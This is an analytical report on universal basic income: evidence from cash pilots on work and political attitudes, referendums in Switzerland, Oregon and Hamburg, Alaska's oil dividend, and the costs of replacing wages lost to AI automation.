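WU Vienna, the university where one of the researchers works, announced that recipients "do not stop working", a fair summary that nonetheless makes the German and American results sound more different than they are. With only 107 recipients, Bernhard and colleagues could rule out only changes in employment of more than about five percentage points in either direction, so they could not rule out a fall of 4.1 points, as in the American trial. Working hours also fell by about the same amount in both countries.

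### What the American pilots add up to

Most American pilots were much smaller than OpenResearch's. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) reviewed 122 pilots that started between 2017 and 2025 and paid about $481 million in total to more than 40,000 people. Corinth and Mayhew both work at the conservative American Enterprise Institute. Only 30 of the pilots assigned the money at random and published employment results.

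Across those 30 pilots, a guaranteed income raised employment by an average of 0.8 percentage points. But in the four with at least 500 recipients, it lowered employment by an average of 3.2 points. The effects were about −5 points in Compton, −4 in Los Angeles, −4 in OpenResearch's trial and zero in Chelsea, Massachusetts. The average effect in the other 26 must therefore have been about +1.4 points.

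In the smaller pilots, the estimated effect on employment ranged from a fall of 19 percentage points in Montgomery County, Maryland, to a rise of 20 points in Denver. Much of this variation is probably chance, because the median pilot had only 151 recipients and the median control group 175 people. If about half of the participants have jobs, a simple comparison of two groups that size has a margin of error of about plus or minus 11 points. Such a comparison would usually miss a real fall of four points, and could easily show a rise.

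Dropout can also skew the results. In the pilots that Corinth and Mayhew could check, an average of 37% of participants had left by the end. Suppose a pilot has 100 recipients and 100 controls, half of each group has a job, and the money has no effect. Thirty-seven people leave each group. Those who leave the control group are a typical mix, but the recipients who leave include 25 jobless people and only 12 workers, perhaps because the jobless ones are embarrassed to say they are still out of work. Of the remaining 63 recipients, 38 have jobs, or 60%, compared with about half of the controls, so the money appears to have raised employment by about 10 points. If recipients with jobs were more likely to leave, the money would appear to have lowered employment.

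Large pilots can have these problems too. The Los Angeles pilot lost 55% of its sample, and the payments in Chelsea lasted less than a year. OpenResearch's trial deserves the most weight because few people dropped out and the researchers could check official earnings records. Its result is close to what other research on extra income would predict. The four large pilots had an average income elasticity of −0.18, meaning that 10% more income goes with about 1.8% less employment. A 40% rise in income would then reduce employment by about 7%. In OpenResearch's sample, 58 in every 100 people had jobs at the start, so about four of those 58 would stop working.

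### How advocates reply

Some advocates accept these figures but dispute what they mean. Gerena (2024), in *How a Sam Altman-backed study into guaranteed income was widely misinterpreted*, blames stereotypes about poor people for the headlines that cash makes them less productive. Gerena, who runs UpTogether, a nonprofit that manages guaranteed income programmes, argues that people should be able to live on one job and have time for their children and fun. This is a reasonable view of a good life, but it won't persuade voters who think people should work as much as they can before others support them.

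A second reply is that some of those who worked less were investing in their future. CBPP, a think tank that favours stronger income support, divides OpenResearch's participants by age in *With Stronger Income Support, Young Adults Shifted Focus From Work to School*. Recipients in their twenties worked 1.84 fewer hours a week than the control group but spent 1.08 more hours in higher education. The payments had no detectable effect on employment among recipients aged 30 and over. Voters may well prefer paying students to paying people to relax. But CBPP warns that a study with so many comparisons will produce some of these patterns by chance, and Vivalt and colleagues found no significant increase in degrees.

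The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) concludes from more than 40 pilots that cash makes people work more. In Seattle, employment among participants rose from 37% to 66%. Without a control group, this is weak evidence, because people who sign up while out of work often find jobs anyway, especially while the economy is recovering from a pandemic. The Project also reports that full-time employment rose by 10 percentage points during the pilot in Ithaca, New York, where Corinth and Mayhew record no effect on having any job. Both can be true if some recipients moved from part-time to full-time work. The Project's figures for Arlington, Virginia, are more convincing because they include a control group, whose median earnings rose 9% while recipients' rose 36%.

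The Economic Security Project also says that people who cut their work hours nearly always gave the time to their families. Vivalt and colleagues' time diaries don't support this for OpenResearch's participants as a whole, because they spent no more time on childcare than the control group. The claim may still be true of some single parents.

### Why an hour or two matters so much

A fall of one or two working hours a week would hardly affect the economy, but people argue about it because they treat it as evidence of whether recipients still contribute. People judge who deserves support partly by reciprocity and effort, and a pilot seems to measure both. A supporter can say that recipients who keep working aren't living off anyone, while an opponent can say that taxpayers are buying free time for those who work less.

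The averages can't settle this argument, partly because they don't show who worked less. If four in every hundred recipients quit a 38-hour job and nobody else changed their hours, the average would fall by about an hour and a half a week. It would fall by the same amount if everyone left work 18 minutes early, five days a week. Most people would probably forgive the second case much more easily.

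Employment is also a crude measure of contribution. In most pilots, a woman who leaves a warehouse job to look after her father lowers the employment figure. Corinth and Mayhew rightly point out that results are hard to compare because some pilots count unpaid carers as employed. The definition of employment also determines whether caring is treated as a contribution, and voters disagree about whether it should be.

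### Did the money change recipients' politics?

Living partly on unconditional cash mostly didn't change what OpenResearch's participants thought of it. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* (Broockman, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found no effect on voting or other political activity, and policy preferences largely stayed the same. Richer Americans tend to vote more and to be more conservative on economic questions, but the extra income didn't change recipients' voting or economic views by nearly as much as that pattern would suggest.

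OpenResearch's *Key Findings* on political attitudes reports a few small exceptions. Recipients felt more favourable towards their state's governor, who had nothing to do with the money. Their feelings towards their own and other racial groups also became about two points warmer on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers think people in a better mood may simply have been kinder to everyone.

The most surprising change was in attitudes to work. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that recipients scored 2% higher than the control group on an index of how much they valued work. They were also more likely to support work requirements for Medicaid, even though they were working slightly less themselves and received $1,000 a month with no conditions.

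Interviews suggest one reason is that many recipients who found a job during the trial credited their own work ethic and doubted that others would use the money as well as they had. Kenzie, who took courses and found a job, thought her former husband would have wasted the opportunity. Recipients can see themselves as deserving and still think that other people need rules. The effect was small, though, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive. People who support work requirements for health insurance also may not want them for a basic income.

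Finland's basic income trial increased voter turnout. *Policy feedback and voter turnout* (Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen, 2024) links trial data to official voting records. Turnout in municipal elections was 36% in the control group and about 3 percentage points higher among recipients. Nearly all the increase came from occasional voters, and it persisted in national elections after the payments ended.

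Extra money doesn't seem to explain the rise in turnout. The trial raised incomes only for recipients who found a job, and their turnout didn't increase. Hirvonen and colleagues think the rise came from how the state treated people. Recipients no longer had to prove to officials that they were looking for work, and they reported more trust in politics and more confidence that they could influence it. The researchers advise caution about the turnout comparison, because recipients who found jobs may have differed from the rest in other ways.

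The American money came from nonprofits, so recipients had no reason to feel differently about the government. That could explain why the results differ, although the trials also involved different people, amounts and welfare systems. If it does, a public programme might gain recipients' support in ways a privately funded pilot can't. But the Finnish turnout data don't show which parties recipients voted for, or whether they wanted to keep a basic income.

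### Did pilots change anyone else's mind?

The Economic Security Project says in another publication that more than 250 American pilots, on a broader definition than Corinth and Mayhew's, have proven that cash is "a legitimate policy tool". The pilots may have shown that cash helps recipients, but that does not show that the public accepts it. Recipients are a tiny part of the electorate, and everyone else knows of the pilots only from the news, if at all.

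In 2022, after more than 60 American pilots, the Jain Family Institute concluded from polls that people still tended to link public benefits to work. This doesn't show that the pilots had no influence, since opinion might have been more hostile without them, or many voters might never have heard of them. Later polls on UBI differ too much from one another to show whether the pilots changed minds.

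An information experiment would be the best way to find out whether pilot results change support for a UBI. One group could read that German recipients kept their jobs, another could read that American recipients worked less, and a third could read nothing about pilots. Researchers would ask everyone whether they support a UBI beforehand, immediately afterwards and a month later. If the American result lowered support by more than the German one raised it, UBI campaigners would have to worry about every pilot with a disappointing result.

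Most short arguments for a UBI failed to raise support, so good results from a pilot might not raise it either. The German result should still be relevant to someone whose only objection is that people would stop working. But someone who thinks it is wrong to pay able-bodied people without asking for anything in return could accept every finding and still oppose a UBI.

Pilots may do more to start debate than to persuade people. Brookings' *Universal basic income pilots*, written while the Finnish trial was running, argues that their main value is starting debates about what the welfare state should do. Attention can also provoke opposition. Voters in Hamburg have rejected a pilot, and several American states have banned them.

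### What no pilot can show

A temporary payment gives people good reason to keep their jobs. A nurse who resigns because she has $1,000 a month for three years may struggle to get her job back when the payments end. If the money were permanent, she might retire early or spend two years training for a better career. Knowing the money would stop also gave German recipients a reason to save, and they would have less reason to do so with a permanent income.

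Nobody in these trials paid a special tax to fund the payments. In a national scheme, a teacher might receive $1,000 a month and pay the same amount in extra tax. She would be no richer, but if the tax took a share of her wages, she would keep less from each extra hour of work. Pilots measure how people respond to becoming richer, so they don't show how she would respond, or the possibly millions of people like her. She might also resent her neighbour's payment, a reaction that matters a great deal for legitimacy but that no donor-funded pilot can produce.

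Paying everyone in a city might change its rents, wages and habits, but a pilot that pays a few hundred people doesn't. Brookings lists prices, firms, pensions and minimum wages among the things that small trials can't test, as well as which existing benefits a UBI should replace. Corinth and Mayhew add social norms. A recipient may feel odd staying at home when all her friends go to work, but less so if they get the same payment and some of them stay at home too.

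The trials also took place in economies with plenty of jobs, at least once the pandemic had eased. If AI left only twenty vacancies for every hundred people looking for work, four of them could stop looking and employers would still fill all twenty. The payment would then have no effect on total employment, so the pilots' main result would matter much less for output than it does today. Voters might still care about it, because the four who stopped looking would be getting money from people who work.

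## What happened when cash for everyone was put to a vote or paid for decades?

Voters in Switzerland, Oregon and Hamburg have rejected plans to pay people cash without asking them to work, by wider margins than most polls on UBI would suggest. By contrast, Alaska has paid an equal sum to nearly all its residents every year since 1982, but the money comes from an oil fund rather than a new tax, and the legislature introduced the payments without a referendum.

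### Switzerland: the amount to follow later

Swiss citizens who collect enough signatures can force a national vote on changing the constitution. *Kein Ja, aber breite Diskussionen zur Vision eines Grundeinkommens* (Gsteiger, 2019) describes how a committee with no party ties used this process to force a vote on a basic income, held on 5 June 2016. The amendment would have required the federal government to pay everyone in the country enough for a decent life, but left the amount and the funding to parliament. The committee suggested 2,500 francs a month (then about $2,560) for adults and 625 francs for children.

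At those rates, the government estimated the cost at 208 billion francs a year, or 35% of national income. It expected 128 billion to come from people's earnings and 55 billion from existing benefits, leaving 25 billion to find elsewhere, according to figures published on the official legal platform Fedlex (2014). Many workers would have received much of their contribution back as basic income.

The Greens and the small Pirate Party recommended a yes vote, while the Swiss government, parliament and almost every other party opposed the initiative. The government's *"Unconditional basic income" popular initiative* argues that fewer people might choose to work, which would worsen a labour shortage, and that the plan would need large tax rises or spending cuts. Politicians on the right added that it would attract immigrants. The campaigners tipped eight million coins onto the square outside parliament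 and handed out ten-franc notes to commuters in Zurich. According to Gsteiger, they knew they couldn't win and mainly wanted a debate.

Only 23.1% voted yes. Support by canton ranged from 12.6% in rural Appenzell Innerrhoden to 36.0% in Basel-Stadt.

Colombo, De Rocchi and colleagues (2016) analysed a telephone survey of 1,513 citizens, conducted in the two weeks after Switzerland's vote on a basic income, in *Analyse der eidgenössischen Abstimmung vom 5. Juni 2016*. Asked for their reasons, 62% of no voters mentioned the funding and 56% the loss of incentives to work. Among yes voters, 40% mentioned social justice and 22% mentioned jobs lost to technology. Another reason, given by 46% of yes voters, was that they liked the basic idea or wanted to start a discussion, so some of them may not have wanted Switzerland to introduce a basic income.

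The survey also tested six arguments from the campaign.

| Argument | Yes voters who agreed | No voters who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland couldn't afford it | 22% | 88% |
| People would lose the incentive to work | 14% | 86% |
| Switzerland would harm itself by acting alone | 36% | 65% |
| It would give unpaid work more value | 89% | 25% |
| It could replace today's benefits at little extra cost | 69% | 13% |
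| It is a sensible answer to future job losses from technology | 78% | 18% |

Automation was a prominent theme in the campaign, but few people who voted no found the argument about it persuasive. Colombo and colleagues point out that these voters may have doubted that technology would destroy jobs, or may have expected job losses but still thought a basic income was the wrong answer. The two groups would probably react very differently to mass layoffs.

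The results show little evidence that people voted out of self-interest. Household income and occupation made no significant difference to how people voted, although a cleaner would have gained much more than a banker. Party preference mattered far more, with 56% of Green supporters in favour, 39% of Social Democrats and 9% of supporters of the pro-business FDP.

### Oregon: a rebate paid for by large companies

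Oregon's Measure 118, on the November 2024 ballot, was closer to what Americans tell pollsters they want. It would have raised the minimum tax on companies with at least $25 million in annual Oregon sales and shared the proceeds equally among residents every year. Bloomberg Government's *Voters Reject Oregon Corporate Hike, Back Georgia Tax Court* (2024) cites an official estimate of up to $15.6 billion in extra revenue and $17.1 billion in rebates over two years. Oregon has a little over four million people, so each would have received less than $200 a month.

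Oregonians rejected the measure by more than three to one. Businesses campaigned hard against it, warning that companies would pass the tax on in higher prices. Politicians in both parties also opposed it, partly because lawyers for the legislature thought careless drafting could take more than $1 billion out of the state's general budget. Supporters disputed that reading. Jefferson Public Radio (2024) reports that even some progressive groups that favour a basic income disliked the idea of sending cheques to wealthy people.

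Most of the money for the yes campaign came from outside Oregon. VanderHart (2024) reports that a few rich Californians spent more than $1 million, which let opponents say the donors were using the state as a guinea pig.

The labour unions' opposition is the most telling. In 2016 they had spent millions supporting a similar corporate tax, Measure 97, whose revenue would have gone to the state. That measure also lost, but with about 41% in favour. The votes were eight years apart and the taxes weren't identical, so the whole difference in support can't be attributed to the rebate. Still, unions that represent teachers and nurses have a reason to prefer a tax that pays for schools and hospitals, so a plan that gives all the money to residents loses some of its likeliest supporters.

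There seems to be no survey of Oregon voters' reasons as detailed as the Swiss one, so it is unclear whether they objected more to the tax, the rebate or the way the measure was written.

### Hamburg: a vote on an experiment

Hamburg voters rejected a basic income trial in a referendum on 12 October 2025. The city would have paid 2,000 randomly chosen residents up to €1,346 a month for three years, plus health insurance, while researchers studied the effects. Organisers expected the trial to cost about €50 million, according to Walzberg's *Voters in Hamburg, Germany decline to experiment with basic income by referendum*.

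The city would have deducted recipients' other income from the payment, so the trial would not have tested a true UBI. Paying all 2,000 the full amount for three years would have cost about €97 million before health insurance, so the organisers must have expected these deductions to be large.

A citizens' group proposed the trial, and the Left was the only party in the city's parliament to back it. The governing Social Democrats and Greens said that the trial was expensive, that other pilots had already answered the question, and that the payment wasn't really unconditional. The Hans Böckler Foundation, which is close to the unions, feared that politicians would use the cost of a basic income as an excuse to abolish other benefits, including pensions, and that employers would feel less obliged to pay a living wage.

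The trial lost with 37.3% in favour, according to Statistikamt Nord's *Volksentscheide und Referenden in Hamburg seit 1998*. Hamburg also requires yes votes from at least a fifth of the electorate. Turnout was 43.7%, so about 16% of the electorate voted yes, and the proposal would have failed even if nobody had voted against it.

On the same day, 53.2% approved a measure requiring Hamburg to become climate neutral by 2040, five years earlier than planned. If everyone who took part voted on both measures, at least 16% voted for the climate target and against the trial. Neither opposition to change nor obedience to politicians fully explains their votes. *Hamburg referendum backs more ambitious climate action, 2040 net-zero target* (Amelang, 2025) reports that only the Left openly supported the climate measure, and that the mayor had warned of driving bans and costly renovations.

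Cost doesn't explain the difference well. Hamburg has around two million residents, so the trial would have cost each of them about €25 over three years. Trade unions and tenants' associations campaigned for the climate target, whereas the best-known labour think tank spoke against a basic income. Cleaner air also benefits everyone in the city, while the trial would have given money to one resident in a thousand. Without a survey of voters, nobody can say which of these differences mattered more.

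### Did the polls get it wrong?

Polls that asked about the actual proposal predicted the results well. Swissinfo's *Poll finds basic income proposal doomed to fail* reported that 24% of respondents said they would vote yes six weeks before the Swiss vote, in which 23.1% of voters did. The Northwest Progressive Institute's headline for its October 2024 poll described Oregonians as "poised to reject" the rebate, according to Cliffipedia's *Oregon Ballot Measure 118*.

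Polls about the general idea of a basic income find more support than votes on specific proposals. *Das Grundeinkommen heilt nicht alles*, by Zucker, describes a 2016 YouGov poll in which three quarters of Germans liked the idea of an unconditional basic income. The poll was for Mein Grundeinkommen, the association that later funded the German pilot. Another survey that year found 45% support, and nine years later 37.3% of Hamburg's voters backed a trial. These numbers aren't strictly comparable, since someone can like a basic income and think another pilot is a waste of money, or dislike it and still be curious about the results. In the United States, about 60% of people support a UBI funded by technology companies in polls, but fewer than a quarter of Oregon's voters chose a payment funded by large companies in general.

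A campaign can cause a fall like that without any single argument persuading many people, because one objection is enough for a voter to reject the whole plan. Suppose 60 out of 100 voters like the idea. Opponents then say that prices will rise, that the rich will get cheques, that the plan is carelessly drafted and that outsiders are paying for the campaign. If each argument puts off a fifth of the remaining supporters, support falls to 48, then 38, then 31, and finally about 25.

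Turnout may also matter, since fewer than half of eligible voters took part in Switzerland and Hamburg. Non-voters might have been more favourable, but a politician who has to win a vote can't rely on their support.

### Bans by American states

*2026 Mid-Session Trends in State Preemption* (2026) counts five American states that have gone further and banned cities from trying. Arkansas was the first, in 2023, followed by South Dakota, Idaho and Iowa, and then Kansas in 2025. Legislators in Wisconsin and Arizona also passed bans, but Democratic governors vetoed them.

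Kansas law forbids cities and counties to spend tax revenue on regular cash payments to individuals unless the legislature agrees or federal law requires the payments. According to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Prohibition on Guaranteed Income Programs; HB 2101* (2025), the ban covers programmes that use tax revenue, so one funded entirely by donations should still be legal.

The Foundation for Government Accountability, a conservative group in Florida, leads the campaign for these bans. According to Capital & Main, its main arguments are that the payments discourage work and make people dependent. Route Fifty's *States take aim at local basic income programs* (2024) describes a bill that exempts programmes whose recipients must work, look for work, or attend training. Legislators who write such an exemption evidently object more to the lack of a work or training requirement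 than to the cash, as the research on reciprocity and effort would predict.

Texas used the courts to stop a local cash programme. Harris County, which includes Houston, planned to pay about 1,900 low-income residents $500 a month for eighteen months. In April 2024 the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, sued, arguing that the Texas constitution forbids gifts of public money to individuals. The state's Supreme Court stopped the payments less than an hour before they were due to go out. FOX 26 Houston's *Uplift Harris* quotes the judges as seeing "serious doubt" about whether the programme was constitutional, although they didn't rule on that question. The county drew up a second version but gave up after Paxton sued again.

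These bans are weaker evidence of public opinion than the referendums, because legislators passed them and most voters may never have noticed. Michigan Public's *After a boom in cash aid to tackle poverty* (2024) points out that some of the states had no programmes to ban. But the bans show that a change of control at another level of government can end or save a local scheme. *Can political leadership help move guaranteed income from temporary pilots* (Mureithi, 2026) notes that Georgia's next governor, Keisha Lance Bottoms, helped set up a pilot as mayor of Atlanta and could now protect others from a ban.

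### How Alaska turns oil into a dividend

Alaska's state government owns much of the land that its oil comes from, and companies pay it royalties. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the money. Politicians can spend only the fund's earnings, not its principal. Each year they use part of those earnings to pay the same amount to every eligible resident, including children.

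Alaska's Permanent Fund was worth $91.9 billion in the latest annual report and sent $3.8 billion to the state, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). That was about two thirds of the revenue that lawmakers can spend as they like. Most of the money pays for public services.

The dividend is small and unpredictable. It was $1,100 in 2017, rose to $3,284 in 2022 and fell to $1,000 in 2025, which KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) describes as the smallest ever after inflation. In 2026 it was $1,200, including $200 for energy costs. Some Alaskans spend it on tyres or a holiday. Fortune (2025) reports that for others it is a vital supplement in a state where food and fuel can be very expensive.

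Alaskans are attached to this arrangement. In a 1999 advisory vote, more than 80% of voters opposed using some of the fund's earnings to help balance the state budget. Persily (2026), in *PFD promises are a political pest that spoils summer*, complains that politicians promise bigger dividends every election year, which suggests that voters still care about them.

### The dividend against the schools

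For decades, a formula based on the fund's earnings determined the dividend. After oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the 2016 payment, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the veto. According to the Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024), legislators have set the amount in annual budget negotiations since 2017, where it competes with other spending.

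The argument is so bitter because the sums are large. In 2025 Alaska's governor, Mike Dunleavy, proposed a dividend of about $3,900, and legislators approved $1,000. Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) puts the cost of the smaller payment at $685.3 million. With the same number of recipients, Dunleavy's would have cost around $2.7 billion, more than the state's education department ($1.4 billion) and health department ($1.1 billion) combined.

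Defenders of a large dividend reply that cutting it is an unfair way to pay for services. Keithley (2026), in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response*, argues that cuts hurt low- and middle-income families most. The difference between a $3,900 dividend and a $1,000 one was worth $11,600 to a family of four. That is 23% of a $50,000 income, but only about 4% of a $300,000 income. An income tax that raised the same amount would take more from the richer family, but Alaska has no state income tax. However, poorer families may depend more on public schools and health care, so the comparison is incomplete without knowing what the money buys.

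Legislators have tended to approve larger dividends in election years since 2020, according to the Juneau Empire. The latest example, 2026, is weak because that year's dividend would have matched 2025's without the energy payment.

### Why has it lasted?

Alaskans may see the oil as theirs and the dividend as an owner's share, which would help explain the 1999 result. Even so, politicians cut the payment by more than two thirds between 2022 and 2025. Believing in shared ownership doesn't settle how much of the money should be paid in cash, because the public also owns the fund when it pays for schools.

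Oregon's rebate would also have gone to everyone, and this seems to have lost it some support. Universality probably does more to protect a payment people already receive, and Oregonians had not yet received theirs. More than 600,000 Alaskans, most of the population, get the dividend, so a politician who cuts it takes money from nearly every voter at once.

The Alaska dividend's small size also helps because hardly anyone can stop working on $1,000 a year, so opponents can't plausibly say that it supports idle people. Swiss campaigners suggested 30,000 francs a year, and more than half of no voters mentioned work incentives. But Oregon voters rejected a small payment too, and small size can't explain why Alaskans resist cuts to theirs.

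The lack of a visible tax is the explanation that best fits all these cases. In the three referendums, opponents could point to somebody who would pay, whether workers, companies and their customers, or the city. Alaskans paid no income tax to fund their dividend, and while oil money was plentiful, they gave up few public services for it. When the money ran short, paying the dividend visibly reduced public spending, and politicians began to cut the dividend.

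Alaska alone can't show which of the four features matters, because all four have been present together for over forty years. Alaskans have also had decades to get used to the dividend, and nobody knows how they would have voted on it in 1982.

### If the jobs had gone

None of these votes took place amid mass unemployment, and for most Alaskans the dividend has always come on top of other income. Swiss employers were short of workers, so voters could reasonably worry about losing more of them. If AI left few jobs to fill, that objection would be much weaker, and more people would gain from a basic income than lose.

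Automation might strengthen the objection about funding. The Swiss plan needed 208 billion francs, and the government expected to take 128 billion of that from people's earnings. If automation halved total earnings and the state took the same share, it would collect only 64 billion. The other 64 billion would have to come from the owners of the machines. Oregon's voters were told that companies would pass such a tax on to them.

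## Could the popular policies replace lost wages?

If half of all American jobs disappeared for good, at every level of pay, while machines kept output at today's level, a UBI or a job guarantee could replace a substantial part of the lost wages. Retraining and unemployment insurance could replace very little. A public fund could match a UBI only if it were far larger than the one Sanders proposes.

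Wages and salaries were running at $13.4 trillion a year in May 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Compensation of Employees, Received* (2026), so workers would lose about $6.7 trillion a year if half of that pay disappeared. Employers pay another $2.8 trillion, mostly towards pensions and insurance, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Losing half of that too would bring the total loss to about $8 trillion a year. If the owners of the machines received all of this money instead, national income (what Americans earn from work and property) would stay at $26.4 trillion, its early 2026 level according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *National Income* (2026).

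### A payment to everyone

If a government collects a share *t* of national income and divides it equally, everyone receives *t* times the average income. This holds whatever the government calls the payment and whichever tax it uses.

The United States had 341.8 million people in July 2025, according to WorldAtlas' *How Many People Are In The US?*, and the Census Bureau's *Older Adults Outnumber Children in 11 States* (2025) counts 73.1 million children a year earlier. That leaves about 269 million adults, and national income averages around $98,000 per adult. Most adults earn much less, because the average includes profits that companies keep and the very rich pull it up.

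A UBI of $1,500 a month is $18,000 a year, or about 18% of the $98,000 in national income per recipient. To fund it, the government would have to collect about 18% of national income, or $4.8 trillion a year. The full amount would be on top of existing taxes, which pay for schools, pensions and the army, unless the UBI replaced some current benefits.

The $4.8 trillion is the gross cost, and the net cost is lower because most recipients would also pay some of the tax. With a flat tax at rate *t* on all income, each adult gains *t* times the difference between the average income and their own. The table applies this to 100 imaginary adults whose incomes average $98,000 both before and after automation.

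| Group | Income before automation | Net gain from the UBI | Income after automation | Net gain from the UBI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest 50 | $30,000 | $12,500 | $5,000 | $17,100 |
| Next 40 | $100,000 | −$400 | $80,000 | $3,300 |
| Richest 10 | $430,000 | −$61,000 | $635,000 | −$98,600 |

Before automation, about 35% of the money goes to other people and the rest returns to those who paid it. For the whole country, that would make the net cost $1.7 trillion. After automation, the share rises to 55% and the net cost to $2.7 trillion, even though the payment and the tax rate are the same. People without wages pay hardly any tax, so the rich have to pay more of the total.

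A payment of $18,000 replaces 30% of a lost $60,000 wage. Paying every adult $60,000 would take about 61% of national income. Paying only the people who had lost their jobs, and replacing all $6.7 trillion of their lost wages, would take about 25%. But displaced lawyers would then get more than displaced cleaners indefinitely, and people who had never found a job would get nothing.

### A fund large enough to live on

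A public fund that pays out 4% of its value each year needs $450,000 of assets to give one adult $18,000 a year. For 269 million adults, it would need about $121 trillion, or more than four and a half years of national income. If the government put in $1 trillion a year, and the fund earned 4% above inflation and paid nothing out, it would take about 45 years to save that much.

The AI companies aren't worth nearly enough today. Nvidia, which designs AI chips, became the world's most valuable company again in November 2026 (Ehsan, 2026, *Nvidia Took Back the World’s Biggest Company Title From Apple*). If Nvidia were worth $5 trillion, the fund would have to own 24 companies of that size outright. If the largest AI companies were worth $20 trillion in total, the half that Sanders wants the public to own would pay each adult about $1,500 a year, a little more than Alaska's recent dividends.

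Automation could make the same shares much more valuable. If all $8 trillion that workers lost became profit, and investors paid $25 for each dollar of annual profit, the shares would gain $200 trillion in value. A fund that already held 60% of them could pay everyone $18,000. But the fund would have to acquire the shares before their price rose, or take them without paying. It would also have to own the right companies, since the profits might go to chip makers or to firms that use AI rather than to those that develop it. Competition might also turn much of the gain into lower prices, which would help people without wages only if they had some other income to spend.

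### Courses without vacancies

Retraining can replace a worker's whole wage, or more, if they find a job afterwards. But if a hundred people are competing for twenty vacancies, retraining mostly changes which twenty are hired. It raises total employment only if it fills jobs that would otherwise have stayed empty, or if the trainees start businesses that hire people.

Some such jobs may exist. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) mentions skilled work in data centres and energy infrastructure, which may pay more than the jobs AI replaces. But it also cites earlier research in which displaced workers had large, lasting earnings losses. And there aren't enough openings for electricians to employ 80 million people, a number equal to roughly half of the country's jobs.

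### Insurance against something permanent

Most American states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks. A worker who earned $60,000 a year and received half her pay for that long would get $15,000. If she didn't work for a decade, this would replace 2.5% of the $600,000 she would otherwise have earned.

Lawmakers could remove the time limit, but contributions from wages couldn't fund the benefits. If everyone earned the same, benefits at half pay would cost each worker about 2% of wages with 4% of the labour force unemployed, but 50% if there were as many displaced people as workers. In the second case, the benefits would total about $3.3 trillion a year, or 13% of national income. The country could afford that if it taxed profits as well as wages, but the scheme would no longer be insurance that workers had paid for themselves.

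### Eighty million things to do

A full-time job at $15 an hour pays $31,200 a year. The employer's payroll tax adds about $2,400, and if supervision, tools and premises cost another quarter of the wage, a guaranteed job costs the state about $41,000 a year. Eighty million such jobs would cost $3.3 trillion, or about 13% of national income. That is less than the gross cost of the UBI, and each worker would receive much more than a UBI recipient, because the state would pay 80 million people instead of 269 million. The cost would rise if people in worse-paid jobs moved to the scheme.

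Finding enough useful work would be harder than finding the money. The Census Bureau counted 61.2 million Americans aged 65 or over in 2024. If the state hired a full-time companion for each of them, it would still need to find work for nearly 19 million people.

Machines might be able to do much of that work more cheaply. If a machine can do an hour's filing for $5 and the state pays a person $15 to do it, $10 of that is a cash transfer that the person has to work to receive. Some workers might still prefer this to a cheque, though probably not those who want a job for its sense of purpose.

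### Where the taxable income would be

Employees' pay, including benefits, made up about 62% of national income in late 2025, according to Federal Reserve figures. (This is higher than the labour shares quoted earlier, partly because national income excludes wear and tear on buildings and machines.) If half of all jobs disappeared, pay's share would fall to about 31%.

Funding the $1,500 UBI from a tax on wages alone would take 36% of wages today and 72% after automation. All other income, which includes profits, rents and the earnings of self-employed people, would grow from about $10 trillion to $18 trillion. Funding the UBI from this other income alone would take nearly half of it today, but about 26% after automation. Lost wages therefore don't make the payment unaffordable, as long as the government can tax the people and companies that receive the money instead.

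Who receives the income depends on what becomes scarce. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) assumes that production needs both physical capital, such as factories, chips and robots, and thinking, which people or AI can supply. The thinking directs the machines, so more of either is of little use without the other.

In their model, as long as some essential tasks still need people, those tasks limit how fast the economy can grow, so the people who do them are well paid. Wages eventually settle at a stable share of income, and the share earned by AI software shrinks towards zero. If AI can do every essential task, thinking becomes plentiful and physical capital scarce. The share of income going to physical capital then rises towards 100%, while the share going to wages falls towards zero. Owners of AI software may earn a great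 deal, but only temporarily.

A tax on the use of AI models, often called a token tax, could therefore raise plenty of money at first and much less later. Taxes on chips, data centres and robots would keep raising money for longer. The income of a public fund that owned only AI software companies could also fall over time.

Growiec and colleagues favour either a UBI that is funded by capital taxes and rises with capital income, or "universal basic capital", which gives everyone a right to a share of that income. People shouldn't be able to sell this right, because sales would concentrate ownership again.

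These conclusions rest on the strong assumptions that AI stays under human control, that each kind of capital remains as unequally owned as it is now, and that owners and workers earn roughly what their capital or labour contributes. The model gives no dates or amounts. Unlike in the scenario here, all workers displaced by partial automation in the model move into tasks that machines can't do. Half of all jobs would disappear for good only if people couldn't make that move, or if the economy were on its way to full automation.

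### Why a basic income wouldn't slow automation

A UBI would support people who lost their jobs, but it might not affect how many jobs firms automate. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show why with a model of competing firms that all know displaced workers will buy less.

One of their numerical examples, converted into dollars, has seven identical firms. Each pays workers $100 per task and could use AI instead for $30, saving $70. Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay through new jobs or benefits, and workers spend half of their income on the firms' products. Each automated task therefore leaves the worker with $70 less and reduces the seven firms' combined sales by $35. The firm that automated the task loses only $5 of those sales, and its rivals lose the other $30.

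The cost of adapting the business to AI also rises as a firm automates more, from almost nothing for the first task to $100 for the last. A firm gains $65 from each task before that cost, so it automates 65% of its tasks. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the full $35 in lost sales from each task and stop at 35%. All of them would make more profit, but a firm that held back alone would still lose sales because of its rivals' layoffs and would miss the savings.

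A UBI gives every firm some extra sales no matter how much the firm automates, so automating the next task still saves it $70 and costs it $5 in sales. Firms therefore still automate 65% of their tasks. A tax on profits doesn't change this, because the choice that makes the most profit before a 30% tax also makes the most after it. A tax of $30 on each automated task lowers the share to 35%, because it charges each firm for the sales its rivals lose.

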